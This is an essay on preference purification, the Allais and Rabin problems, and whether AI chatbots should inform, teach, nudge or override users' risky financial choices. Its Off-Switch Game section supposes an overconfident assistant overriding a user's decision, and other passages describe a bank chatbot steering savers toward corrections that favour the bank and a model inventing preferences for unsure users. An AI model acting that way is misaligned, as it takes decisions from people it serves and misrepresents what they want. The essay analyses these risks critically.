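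### Preference purification

Economists who want to correct people's choices without imposing their own values usually try to work out what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman named this approach "preference purification".

Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed an explicit method for risky choices in 2001. A doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about hypothetical gambles with her health, and her answers conflict. The doctor fits prospect theory to the answers, which gives him a utility function, a probability weighting function and a measure of how much more she weighs losses than gains. He keeps the utility function, discards the other two, and picks the treatment with the highest expected utility.

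Suppose a person gives the popular pair of answers to the common ratio problem, the sure 3,000 and then the 20% chance of 4,000. Let her utility be 1 for 4,000 and 0 for winning nothing. If she weights probabilities by the formula given earlier, with σ = 0.7, she will give these answers whenever her utility for 3,000 is between about 0.68 and 0.87. Without the weighting, she should take the sure 3,000 only if its utility is above 0.80. So the method changes her first answer if her utility for 3,000 is 0.75, and her second if it is 0.85. If the doctor has enough of her other answers to estimate her utilities, he can tell which case applies.

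The method therefore picks a direction, but only by assuming that the weighting is an error. Infante and colleagues ask where the error is. The chooser acts as if she held a false belief about the probabilities, but she does not hold one, because the experimenter has told her the probabilities and she would answer 1% if asked how likely a 1% outcome was.

They allow the doctor a more modest defence, which they call regularisation. He may adjust the patient's answers to fit the theory he wants to use, as long as he doesn't claim to have found her real preferences. Bleichrodt and colleagues conceded that the existence of true underlying preferences is controversial, and offered their method as the best available when someone has to decide using poor data. That is a fair excuse when the patient is unconscious, but a chatbot's user can answer more questions.

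### The inner rational agent

The general argument of Infante and colleagues against purification has four premises:

1. A purified preference must not change with irrelevant features of the situation. Otherwise the adviser faces the original problem again.
2. It expresses the person's own judgment of what is good for her, so it cannot take its consistency from an outside measure such as price.
3. Its consistency must therefore come from her own reasoning. She must be capable of reasoning that, when free of error, ranks all the options consistently.
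4. Nobody has shown that people have this capacity, and even perfect reasoning may leave some options unranked.

If so, inconsistent choices alone are not evidence of bad reasoning, and there may be no purified preference to find. Infante and colleagues call the supposed capacity an inner rational agent, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its decisions.

They defend the fourth premise with the example of Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but perfect knowledge, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. Unless there is a correct rate of exchange between health and enjoyment, this knowledge need not determine which he should choose, and he makes no error in reasoning if he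 takes whichever is in front. If rationality required him to rank everything, he would have to make up a ranking, and there would be no reason to think that Joe had it all along.

Hausman replied that we can purify preferences without assuming an inner agent. Suppose Joe cares about his health and appearance in general and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks we can infer from these ordinary facts that Joe would prefer the fruit if he were free of error.

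Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answered in *On the Econ within* (2016) that the regret depends on the situation too. Joe regrets eating the cake when he stands in front of a mirror and isn't hungry. But if he had come to the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he might have regretted that instead. He values health, small pleasures, keeping to his resolutions and occasionally being spontaneous, and he weighs them differently in different situations. Asking him which weighting reflects his true preference doesn't help if his answer also depends on the situation he is in.

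Hausman is right that some cases are clear, and a person who regrets the same choice wherever she is asked about it is close to a clear case. The Allais choices are less clear. Someone who takes B and wins nothing may regret it for years, but someone who takes C may equally regret passing up a chance at $5 million that was only one percentage point smaller than C's chance of winning. Few people have a lifelong concern that favours one way of making these choices consistent over the other, as Joe's concern for his health favours fruit.

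### Consistency without an inner agent

A later defence of purification drops the third premise and relies instead on structural rationality, which concerns only whether a person's attitudes fit together, whatever process produced them. A person's purified preferences are those she would have if her attitudes were consistent but otherwise as close as possible to what they are now. This gives a clear sense in which her actual preferences are mistaken, without requiring a hidden reasoner.

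This view has a problem when two consistent versions of a person are equally close to the real one. Joe can become consistent by giving up the cake or by giving up his intention to stay healthy. Defenders of the view can break the tie if they treat preferences as evidence of a person's welfare rather than as what it consists in. They can then settle Joe's case with other evidence, such as the general truth that health is good for people. In the Allais problem, a person can also become consistent by changing either one of her answers, but there is no comparable truth that people are better off cautious or better off bold.

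Thoma (2026) argues in *The precision fallacy* that ties like this are common and that they defeat purification even if expected utility theory is the correct theory of rationality. Someone looking for a flat may care about its size, its distance from work and how close it is to nature. She has no exact rate at which she would trade a longer commute for more space, so she chooses differently on different days. Expected utility theory requires her to have such a rate, and so to have, for example, an exact size at which she would start to prefer a larger flat in a worse location to a smaller one in a better location. But neither the theory nor her present desires determine what that size is. The fallacy is to infer that, because she ought to have some precise preference, there is a particular one she ought to have.

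Thoma applies this to risk. An Allais chooser can resolve her inconsistency in a more cautious or a less cautious way, and Thoma hypothesizes that often no psychological fact about her determines which way better reflects her attitude to risk. Nobody has tested this hypothesis directly, but it would explain why many of the Cornell students who revised their answers said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted.

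An adviser who fills the gap anyway tends to bring in his own values. Thoma's example is the use of prospect theory to remove biases, which she says imposes risk neutrality about how far a person's desires are satisfied. Someone who is neutral in this sense can still be cautious about money if each further dollar matters less to her. But the saver who values every dollar equally and weights good outcomes by p² is cautious only because of that weighting. Removing it as a bias raises the share's value to her from $7,500 to $12,500, so the corrected saver buys it.

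Economists could ask people to make their preferences precise, but Thoma considers that impractical on a large scale and notes that it would make purification unnecessary. Neither objection applies to a chatbot talking to one person. But if that person settles on a preference during the conversation, they have partly created it there, and the chatbot's wording may have influenced it.

### Rabin's small bet

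Someone can make their choices in the Allais problem consistent by changing either one, but Rabin's theorem about small bets seems to allow correction in only one direction. Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, considers someone who maximises the expected utility of her wealth and values each extra dollar no more than the one before. If she would refuse a 50–50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110 at any level of wealth, she would also refuse a 50–50 bet that risks $1,000, however much she could win.

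To see why, divide her wealth into blocks of $110. Since she refuses the small bet, the next $110 is worth no more to her than the last $100 she already has. That $100 is the top part of a $110 block, where dollars matter least, so it is worth at most 10/11 of the block. Each block is therefore worth at most 10/11 of the block below it. Let the block just below her present wealth be worth 1. Then all the blocks above it are together worth at most

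10/11 + (10/11)² + (10/11)³ + … = 10

however many of them she wins. If she loses money, the first eight blocks to go are together worth at least

1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁷ ≈ 11.4.

So a loss of $880 already costs her more than any gain could bring, and a loss of $1,000 costs her more still.

The refusal has strange consequences even if it doesn't hold at every level of wealth. In another of Rabin's examples, a risk-averse person turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever she has less than $350,000. At $340,000, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670.

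Hardly anyone would stand by a refusal of the large bet, but this doesn't show that a system should get her to accept the small one. The argument linking the two requires her to refuse the small bet over a wide range of wealth, and it assumes that she judges outcomes by her total wealth. Rabin himself concludes that this assumption is wrong and thinks loss aversion explains the small refusal better. If losses count a little more than twice as much as gains, she refuses an even chance of gaining $110 or losing $100 but accepts an even chance of gaining $2,500 or losing $1,000. If she instead values dollars equally and weights the better outcome by the square of its probability, she accepts any even-chance bet in which she could gain more than three times what she could lose. Either rule lets her refuse the small bet and accept a generous large one. Her answers then refute one explanation of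 her caution, and a system that pushed her to take every favourable small bet would be removing a dislike of losses that she may want to keep.

The best argument for changing someone's refusal of a small bet is that people face many such bets. An even chance of losing $100 or gaining $200 may look unattractive on its own, but a hundred of these bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and only a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money overall. Rabin notes that people tend to judge each risk in isolation. Someone who faces many small risks, such as whether to insure each of her appliances, might change her mind for her own reasons once she sees them added up.

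### Telling preferences from biases

In all these cases, an observer has to infer what a person wants from her choices alone, but those choices also depend on how she turns her wants into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call what she wants a reward function and the way she turns it into choices a planner, which includes all her biases. They prove that any reward function fits a person's behaviour, because one can always pair it with a planner that produces exactly that behaviour regardless of what she wants.

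The saver's refusal to exchange her $11,000 for the business share fits at least these four accounts.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|
| More money, with each dollar mattering less than the last (square-root utility) | Correctly | Keeping the $11,000 |
| More money, with each dollar mattering equally, and also safety for its own sake (weights of p²) | Correctly | Keeping the $11,000 |
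| More money, with each dollar mattering equally | Wrongly, because she underweights good outcomes by p² | Buying the share |
| Less money (square-root utility with the sign reversed) | Wrongly, because she always picks the option she likes least | Giving the money away |

The last account is absurd, but her choices don't rule it out. Someone with square-root utility who always picks the best option makes the same choices as someone with the negative of that utility who always picks the worst.

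Armstrong and Mindermann make a good case that simplicity alone will not identify her preferences. They measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both signs adds very little to the program, so the last row is about as simple as the first. One of the simplest accounts is that she wants to do precisely what she does, which makes every choice correct. They argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account is longer because it has to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. The whole result also assumes a programming language in which operations like reversing a sign are short.

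They conclude that a system needs some assumptions about what people want and how they go wrong, and that it cannot get these assumptions from observing behaviour. People make such assumptions about each other all the time. Everyone would reject the fourth row. The second and third rows are harder to judge because people disagree about whether weighting probabilities is a bias.

More evidence can rule out some explanations. A system could offer the saver Rabin's small bet, an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. With $11,000 and square-root utility, she should accept because the bet slightly raises her expected utility. If she weights by p², she will refuse. Asking similar questions several times also helps distinguish a lasting tendency from a slip. But the explanations in the second and third rows predict the same answer to every question of this kind, so no number of such choices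 will distinguish them.

Her stated aims might show whether her refusal is an error. If she needs $10,000 for a deposit in the spring, ending up with $2,500 would be much worse than the dollar amounts suggest, and we don't need a bias to explain her refusal. If she is saving for retirement in thirty years and says that a bad year wouldn't trouble her, the refusal looks more like an error. To use such statements, a system has to assume that people mostly know what they want and say so, which is a mild assumption but one that behaviour cannot establish.

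The most direct test is to ask her to reflect. A system could tell her that she is treating an even chance of the good outcome as if it were one in four, and ask whether she means to. Her answer favours the second row if it is yes and the third if it is no. But it is weak evidence, because Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's judgments of their own values and rationality can change with the order of the questions or after they hear an argument, as some people's did in Slovic and Tversky's experiment. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a stricter standard. They set aside choices that people made when they could not properly take in the information, then count only the preferences that stay the same however the options are presented. By that standard, the saver prefers to keep her money if she still says so after seeing the share described both as final amounts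 and as gains and losses. If her answer keeps changing with the description, she may have no settled preference for a system to correct her toward.

### What language models can infer

If a person's choices are consistent, a model could in principle learn her attitude to risk from them and apply it to new decisions. *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (Kim, Kovach and colleagues, 2024) tests this with simulated people who divide a budget of 100 between two assets. Only one asset pays out, and each is equally likely to be that one. If the assets cost 2 and 5 per unit, someone who spends everything on the cheaper one gets 50 or nothing. Someone who buys equal amounts of both gets about 14 either way.

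Two numbers described each simulated person. One was the curvature of her utility for money. The other, β, was her disappointment aversion, the extra weight she gave to the worse outcome. She gave the better outcome a weight of

1 / (2 + β)

which is one half if β is 0 and about 0.34 if β is 0.9. A negative β means that she gives the better outcome more than half the weight. For even chances, disappointment aversion has the same effect as Buchak's risk function, and the saver's p² would correspond to a β of 2. So the test covers both kinds of caution that could explain the saver's refusal.

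In an April 2026 revision of the study, Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5 and the Gemini and Claude models that were current when they collected the data. They showed a model 0, 1, 5, 25 or 125 of a person's past choices, without the formula or the two numbers, and asked it to recommend how she should divide 25 new budgets. They repeated each task 30 times and compared the model's recommendations with what the formula implied she would like best.

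When GPT-5 had seen none of a person's past choices, it recommended whatever maximised expected return, as the saver's chatbot did. Recommendations generally improved as the models saw more choices, but they improved more for some people than for others. GPT-5 learned the curvature of utility better than disappointment aversion. Gemini did best for people with strong disappointment aversion, and Claude learned well across the widest range of people. GPT-5's weakness in learning disappointment aversion matters in practice because most people in the human experiment on which Kim and colleagues based their design were averse to disappointment.

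These conditions favour the model, because the simulated people never made mistakes, contradicted themselves or changed their minds. Kim and colleagues also counted disappointment aversion as part of what a person wants. Someone who considers it a bias could run the same experiment and score the models lower for learning it. The results show that models can extend a consistent pattern of choices to new cases, which is a different task from deciding which parts of the pattern the person would want to keep.

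Models can also misunderstand what real users say they want. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025), 60 people acted out investor profiles in conversation with Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model. Participants read a short story that conveyed their profile's three investment preferences, and the model had to discover those preferences by asking questions. It identified 70% of them on average, where guessing would have scored 50%. A human expert, who spoke to far fewer people, identified 85%. The model scored 82% for the cautious investor, who wanted stable returns and regular dividends. For the risk-taking investor, it scored 53% and the expert scored 89%.

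Some of these failures began when participants confused terms such as growth stocks and value stocks or asked for conflicting things. One kind of user wanted shares in companies selling consumer goods that people buy mainly in good times, but also shares that don't rise and fall with the economy. When users were unsure or contradicted themselves, the model sometimes invented a preference for them.

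The participants then discussed four stocks with the model and ranked them. Takayanagi and colleagues compared each ranking with an expert's ranking for the same profile, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. Participants whose adviser had no information about their profile scored 0.11. When the adviser used the information it had gathered about them, participants scored 0.48 if it had identified most of their preferences correctly and −0.23 if it had not. Advice based on wrongly identified preferences therefore seems to have been worse for these users than advice that ignored their preferences, though the group that received it was small and stronger models may well make fewer such errors.

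In both studies the researchers wrote down the true preferences before the model saw anything, so they could score the model against them. They could make the test harder by simulating a person who makes errors, but they would first have to decide which of her tendencies were errors, and the dispute is about whether the saver's p² is one.

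## Informing, teaching, nudging and overriding: the arguments for and against

A chatbot may be able to help the saver even if it can't determine whether her weighting of p² is an error. Some kinds of help require knowledge of what she ought to choose, but others require much less.

Suppose her bank pays a yearly bonus by lottery on each of her two savings accounts and lets her pick the terms. On the larger account she chooses between

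- A: $1,000 for sure
- B: a 10% chance of $5,000, an 89% chance of $1,000 and a 1% chance of nothing

and on the smaller one between

- C: an 11% chance of $1,000, otherwise nothing
- D: a 10% chance of $5,000, otherwise nothing.

These are the Allais choices with every prize divided by 1,000, and she picks A and D. The bank's chatbot could respond in four ways.

- **Inform.** It gives her facts about the options and leaves the choice as it was. It could tell her that B pays $1,390 on average, that B pays nothing in one year out of 100, and that no utility function for money fits both of her answers.
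- **Boost.** It teaches her a better way to decide, which she can then use unaided. It could show her how to write out any two gambles as numbered lottery tickets and see where they differ. Next year she could do this without the chatbot.
- **Nudge.** It changes how the options appear, so as to steer her choice without removing any of them. It could tick B in advance, or list B first.
- **Override.** It makes or blocks the choice itself, whatever she picked. It could submit B in place of A, or refuse to submit A.

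Under the usual definition, a nudge must also not change people's economic incentives much. *How do Decision Support Systems Nudge?* (Pedrazzoli, D'Asaro and Badino, 2023) quotes this definition from the 2008 book that made the word popular. By this definition, a $200 fee for choosing A would not be a nudge, even though it removes no option.

To nudge or override her, the chatbot has to decide whether B should replace A or C should replace D, and the axioms don't determine which. It can inform her without making that choice. Teaching is less neutral than it looks. A lesson that tells her to cross out every ticket on which two gambles pay the same teaches her the independence axiom. If the lesson only lists the tickets, she can still conclude that the certainty of A matters to her.

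### Borderline cases

Some defaults steer people who never find out about them. If the bank ticks B on a form and she signs it without reading, this is a nudge by definition, because she was free to choose A. But she had no more say than if the bank had overridden her. The philosopher Luc Bovens described such nudges as working "in the dark". *Models of Cognition and Their Applications in Behavioral Economics* gives the example of a restaurant that cut food waste by 20% with a sign approving of second helpings at the buffet and plates 3 cm smaller. Diners could read the sign and disagree with it, but few of them probably noticed that the plates were smaller.

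An unnoticed default can also cause new errors. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, point out that a worker who doesn't know her employer has enrolled her in a pension plan will have less money at the end of each month and may borrow to make up the difference. A default that a person would discover only by accident therefore needs about as much justification as an override.

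A true statement can also be a nudge. "B pays a bonus in 99 years out of 100" and "B leaves you with nothing one year in 100" are both accurate. If the chatbot chooses the first description because it makes her more likely to take B, it is nudging her. It can't be completely neutral, because it has to put something first, but it can give her both descriptions and, if it favours an option, explain why. Pedrazzoli and colleagues compare chatbots to shop assistants, who can sell a jacket by explaining why it suits the customer or by flattering him.

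### The case for choice engines

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote *Nudge* with the economist Richard Thaler, wants AI to help people with choices like these. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2024) describes a "choice engine", a system that uses some facts about a person and what she wants to recommend one or more options. If it only offers a menu, it isn't paternalistic. It is moderately paternalistic if it puts obstacles in front of bad options, such as extra clicks before someone can pick a pension plan with high fees. It is highly paternalistic if it forbids every plan but one, or makes the others extremely hard to get. There is no sharp line between a nudge and an override, because enough extra clicks would stop almost anyone from choosing a plan.

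His argument, which he restates in terms of liberal political philosophy in *Liberal AI* (2026), comes to this:

1. Missing information and biases lead people to make choices that harm their future selves. Sunstein calls these harms internalities.
2. An AI system can detect such errors and need not share them.
3. It can fit its help to each person.
4. It can leave her free to choose something else.
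5. So AI can make people better off while respecting their freedom.

His main example is a buyer who won't pay $800 more for a car that would save her $8,000 in fuel over ten years. One study he cites found that buyers value a dollar of future fuel costs, after ordinary discounting, at only 16 to 39 cents of the car's price.

The argument favors personalized help partly because general measures often affect the wrong people. Sunstein cites evidence that calorie labels have more effect on people with good self-control than on people who struggle with it. In another study, the average person would have paid about a dollar to avoid seeing graphic warnings on sugary drinks. A choice engine could spare people who don't need the warning. Sunstein also counts warnings, reminders and labels as nudges, so part of his case for nudging is a case for informing people.

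### Who defines the error

The claim about internalities is most convincing when people come to regret what they did. Ludwig and colleagues cite a survey in which more than half of Americans aged 60 to 79 wished they had saved more when they were younger. Even here, Sunstein openly assumes that someone is the same person at 30 and at 70, and that she should add up her welfare over her whole life. The evidence on cars is also mixed. Sunstein cites other studies in which buyers respond strongly to fuel prices, and in which more information about fuel economy does not change what they buy.

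The argument applies poorly to the saver's choice of A. Choosing A costs her $390 a year on average but gives her certainty, and it is hard to say what her future self has lost unless she would have preferred the gamble. The experiments on the axioms give no general reason to call such a choice a mistake.

Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a critique of "Liberal AI", focuses on who decides what counts as a bias and what counts as a preference. A choice engine is supposed to steer people toward what they would choose if they had enough information and no biases, so whoever builds it has to make that decision, and the user experiences the result as help. As she follows more of its recommendations, her tastes may come to match what the engine assumed about them, and then her agreement is no longer independent evidence that the assumptions were right. Sunstein concedes a related weakness,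 that the system may have biases of its own, including some that no human shares.

Ludwig and colleagues offer a partial reply. They write the choice a person makes as the choice that is best for her plus an error:

D = D* + ε

People who oppose all interference assume that ε is close to zero, while people who nudge assume that it has the same sign for everybody, or at least for most people. They might assume, for example, that most people save too little. But a person who is about to be evicted may need to save less. Ludwig and colleagues therefore want algorithms to aim at each person's own D*, which they define as what she would choose after carefully considering all the information available at the time. They call this "reflective equilibrium", a term borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls.

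They also propose testing whether a system helps people reach their considered judgment by giving a small random sample of its users other information and suggestions and seeing how many change their minds. People who have reached that judgment should be less likely to change their minds.

This test would catch a system that talks people into choices they abandon as soon as they hear the other side. Since Savage's and Allais's arguments each changed many minds in Osnabrück, many savers would probably fail it whichever pair of Allais choices they had made, which would be a reason for the system not to steer them. A stable answer is necessary for a considered judgment but doesn't prove that someone has made one, because a person who follows the system out of habit and ignores anything else she hears would also pass.

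### The seller's interests

The saver's present choices, A and D, cost the bank $1,500 a year on average. If the bank's chatbot persuades her to swap D for C, her choices satisfy independence and cost the bank $1,110. If it persuades her to swap A for B instead, her choices also satisfy independence but cost the bank $1,890. The bank can pick the cheaper correction and truthfully claim to have removed an inconsistency.

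Personalised help makes this easier. A system that has learned how much she will give up for certainty can use that to find an account that suits her, or to sell her an overpriced guarantee. In *Algorithmic Harm*, Sunstein and Bar-Gill (2026) attribute both the benefits and the harms of consumer algorithms largely to personalisation, and think unsophisticated consumers are especially vulnerable. When Sunstein asked ChatGPT in 2024 for a guide to manipulating people into buying an expensive car, it listed ten techniques and noted that they raised ethical concerns. The techniques included showing buyers much more expensive cars first and quoting the monthly payment instead of the price.

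Sunstein's answer is to update consumer protection law for AI, and he suggests restrictions on hidden fees and dominated options. Such rules would stop a bank from enrolling savers in an account that is simply worse than another, but not from moving them from D to C, since C has the higher chance of paying something and so isn't dominated.

Ludwig and colleagues put more hope in algorithms that work for the consumer. Firms can invent new ways to confuse people faster than regulators can ban them, but an algorithm could keep up, as a spam filter does. This is a good reply to the fear that AI will mostly serve sellers, provided that the algorithm works in the consumer's interest. If its maker earns a commission on the accounts it recommends, she has the same problem as with the bank's chatbot.

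Advice can be tailored to people without covertly steering them. Ludwig and colleagues take as their model Save More Tomorrow, a programme by Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi in which workers discussed their savings with a consultant and could commit part of their future pay rises to a pension. One company offered the meeting to 315 employees, and 286 accepted. Those who met the consultant fell into three groups that a single default would have treated alike: 28% raised their contributions at once, 56% chose to start at their next pay rise, and 16% chose no increase.

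The consultant still influenced them. His software usually recommended the maximum that the plan allowed, and he had noticed that the average worker who heard this figure did nothing. So he first asked people how much more they were willing to save, and capped the recommended increase at five percentage points unless they offered more. He adjusted what the workers saw to get a better result, but he based the adjustment on what each of them had told him.

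### Practice and delegation

Cosmos Institute's deepest objection applies even to an honest system that is always right. John Stuart Mill thought that people develop judgment by making choices, as they develop muscles by using them. Someone who accepts a good recommendation benefits from the choice but doesn't practice making it. If she does this for years, she may no longer be able to tell when she should opt out, even though she still can. Deferring also becomes more sensible for her as her own judgment gets worse.

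As evidence, the critique cites a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues, in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice assignments and 17% lower on an exam they took without it. That finding concerns people who are supposed to be learning, and it applies imperfectly to choices like the saver's, because people learn very little about small risks from experience. If she took B every year, she would wait a century on average for it to pay nothing. By delegating, she could lose practice in deciding how much certainty is worth to her, which is closer to what Mill had in mind. She can get that practice without working out the odds herself, for instance if the chatbot lays out the tickets and asks for her choice before it gives its own.

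Sunstein's reply does not depend on how good the system is. In *Second-Order Agency* (2024), he distinguishes making a choice from deciding whether to make it oneself. Many people want both kinds of control. Someone who finds a decision burdensome may exercise her agency by handing it to a doctor, an employer or an algorithm. If an institution forces her to choose anyway, Sunstein calls that "choice-requiring paternalism". On this view, if the saver tells the chatbot to pick her terms every January, picking them respects her.

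The reply is convincing for choices she has knowingly handed over. It does not cover a default she never noticed, and it hardly covers a recommendation she accepts only out of habit. To delegate sensibly, she also has to know what rule the chatbot will follow. If it maximises expected value, it will take B and D every year, though she may have thought she was delegating only the arithmetic and keeping her own caution. She must also be able to take the decision back, and Cosmos Institute's worry applies here too, because a person who has lost the habit of judging is less able to use that right.

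### Caring about the outcome or how people reach it

IESE Insight's *People can make rational choices for themselves, so let's help them* describes how Shlomi Sher, Craig McKenzie, Johannes Müller-Trede and Lim Leong distinguish two kinds of choice architect, meaning anyone who designs how options are presented. An outcome-oriented architect is satisfied if a person makes the right choice for the wrong reasons, and may exploit a bias or use a literally true but misleading description to get that result. A process-oriented architect, who is not satisfied with that, gives people relevant information in a form they can use, argues openly for what he thinks best, and lets them decide.

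Sher and colleagues defend the process-oriented approach partly because it respects people's dignity and partly because it keeps their trust. Müller-Trede also thinks that much of the behaviour psychologists label irrational is a reasonable response to information. When a bank recommends an option, for example, a customer may reasonably infer that most people should have it.

Ludwig and colleagues are closer to the outcome-oriented side. They want the choice a person would make on reflection, but an algorithm can do much of the reflecting for her. That is attractive when anyone can check the result. Few people would mind if a well-placed button led a household to leave a more expensive electricity tariff. The choice between A and B has no such check. If someone takes B because the bank preselected it, the outcome is right only if B is right for her, and the best available evidence of that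 is what she would choose once she understood both options. Anyone who designs risky choices and cares about outcomes therefore has to care about the process too.

### Decision aids written by AI

A system might avoid several of these objections by teaching people which information to look up and leaving the choice to them. *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that produces such advice automatically. It models a decision as a series of look-ups, with the person spending time or money on each piece of information before picking an option. Reinforcement learning, which finds a strategy by trial and error, works out which look-ups are worth making. Other programs turn the strategy into short instructions in plain English.

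In a preliminary experiment, 42 people tried to follow a strategy shown either as a flowchart or as hand-written step-by-step instructions. With the instructions, 85% of their clicks agreed with the strategy, compared with 69% with the flowchart. The instructions also cut the time per round from 32 seconds to 21.

The main experiment compared 55 people who saw AI-generated instructions with 54 who did not. Everyone did eight rounds of each of two tasks. In one, they chose between three mortgages whose interest rates were hidden. Each mortgage had one rate for the first year, one for the next five years and one for the last 25, and people could uncover up to three of the nine rates. The rates tended to rise on one mortgage, stay about level on another and fall on the third, which always cost the least overall. The instructions were to uncover the long-term rates first. In the other task, people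 planned a road trip to a city with an airport, and could pay $10 to look up the price of a hotel. Nearly all the airport hotels cost between $260 and $380, but one cost $20, so it made sense to start looking at the far end of the route.

| | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the cheapest mortgage | 46.8% | 80.7% |
| Early look-ups spent on long-term rates | 50.8% | 83.3% |
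| Average road trip score (points) | 237 | 276 |
| Early look-ups spent on final destinations | 35.1% | 63.8% |

Two sentences of advice produced these large effects. People could see the advice and were free to ignore it, and it did not tell them which mortgage to take, so it worked without a hidden default or a loaded description. It also gave them no reason to distrust their own judgment.

The researchers still had to assume what people want, and they defined the best mortgage as the one with the lowest total interest over 31 years. The same advice would harm someone who expects to sell her house after five years, because she should look at the early rates. The mortgage task also had a right answer, while the choice between A and B has none that holds for everyone. An aid for that choice could help someone find the facts, but programmers would need to specify her goal before reinforcement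 learning could find the best strategy, and that goal is in dispute.

The experiment also doesn't show that the instructions were a boost in the strict sense, since nobody tested the participants after taking the instructions away. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that people may have understood why long-term rates mattered or may just have done as they were told. If they only complied, Cosmos Institute's worry about lost practice applies. Earlier work by Frederick Callaway and others, which Becker and colleagues describe, provides better evidence for teaching. People planned better in a different task after an automated tutor had praised them for good planning steps and made them wait after bad ones.

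### When a system should decide for someone

Overriding people also has defenders. *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (Sunstein, 2026) describes "coercive paternalists", who think the evidence on biases greatly strengthens the case for mandates and bans. Sunstein himself starts from a presumption in favor of freedom of choice, but thinks a large enough internality (harm that people's choices do to their future selves) can defeat it. He notes that even free societies require prescriptions for some medicines.

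*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models when a system that aims to do what is best for a person, but is uncertain what that is, should let her stop it. The system can act at once, do nothing, or propose the action and wait for her to allow or forbid it.

Suppose an assistant could move the saver's mortgage to a lower fixed rate, with a heavy penalty if she sells the house early. The move is worth +10 to her if she stays and −10 if she sells, measured in her own utility, and the assistant thinks that she will stay with probability 0.6. If it acts without asking, the expected result is

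0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

while doing nothing yields 0. If it asks and she always answers correctly, she allows the move when it is good and forbids it when it is bad, which yields 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, she sometimes forbids a good move and sometimes allows a bad one, and asking yields

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

This is more than 2 as long as e is below 0.4. She should decide even if she is wrong a third of the time, because she has some idea whether she will sell and the assistant is mostly guessing.

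More generally, suppose the gain and the loss are equal and the assistant thinks the move is good with probability p, where p is at least one half. It should ask if she is less likely to be wrong than it is, that is, if e is below 1 − p. As it becomes surer of what she wants, it has less reason to ask. At p = 0.99 it should override anyone who errs more than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a system with no doubt at all should defer only to someone who never errs. They give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery school, where the car should not offer the child an off switch.

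The danger is an overconfident assistant. Suppose the user errs 20% of the time, and the assistant puts the chance that the move is good at 0.9 when it is really 0.6. The assistant will act without asking, because her 20% error rate is higher than the 10% chance it gives to the move being bad. She will then get 2 on average, instead of the 4 she would get if it asked.

The model also takes e as given, but somebody has to estimate it. Suppose the assistant looks through 100 of her past financial decisions and expects her to be wrong about the mortgage as often as she was wrong in those. In 50 of them she turned down the option with the higher expected value. When she reviews all 100, she regards 10 as mistakes. If the assistant counts the 50 as errors, it sets e at 0.5, finds that asking yields only 1, and overrides her. If it counts only the 10 she regards as mistakes, it sets e at 0.1, finds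 that asking yields 5, and leaves the decision to her. So with the same record, whether the assistant overrides her depends on whether it counts her caution as an error.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people are less likely to err when more is at stake. This is plausible for slips, but the Allais pattern tends to appear when the prizes are large, at least in hypothetical choices. A system that counted the pattern as an error could therefore judge a person least reliable in the decisions that matter most to her, and take those decisions away first.

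People who have no settled preference face a similar problem. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that someone who must choose between options she cannot rank will look irrational to the system, because she may choose differently when it asks again. If she in effect picks at random, a system that assumes she has a hidden ranking will conclude that she is wrong half the time. In the mortgage example, that error rate is enough for the system to override her, although neither answer would have been a mistake. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that such systems must allow for preferences that leave some options unranked, which would also suit Thoma's flat-hunter.

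The calculation leaves out the value she places on deciding for herself. If that is worth 1 to her regardless of how the mortgage turns out, asking yields 7 − 10e, and she should decide as long as e is below 0.5. The calculation also assumes that the assistant acts only in her interest, which is not a safe assumption about the bank's chatbot. So the model supports overriding people only when an independent system is very likely to be right, the person is demonstrably unreliable, and the standard for calling her unreliable is one she would accept. A toddler in a car meets these conditions, except perhaps the last, but an adult who picks A and D does not.

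### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. According to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI's announcement of an earlier revision, the document explains how a model should balance users' autonomy with precautions against facilitating harm or abuse. That revision also endorsed intellectual freedom, the idea that AI should let people explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions.

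Refusing to help the saver choose A and D would be hard to defend in these terms, because her choices harm nobody and put only a bonus at risk. The case for refusing is stronger if she asks for help putting all of her $11,000 into the relative's business, since she could lose most of what she has. But if the model refused, she could still buy the share, and she would do so without hearing that, on her own estimate, she has an even chance of ending the year with $2,500.

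## How language models choose under risk and ambiguity

A system that corrects people's inconsistencies should be consistent itself, and a system that chooses for them applies some attitude to risk. Researchers have tested language models for three properties that are easy to confuse: obeying the axioms, maximising expected value, and giving the same answer when a question is reworded.

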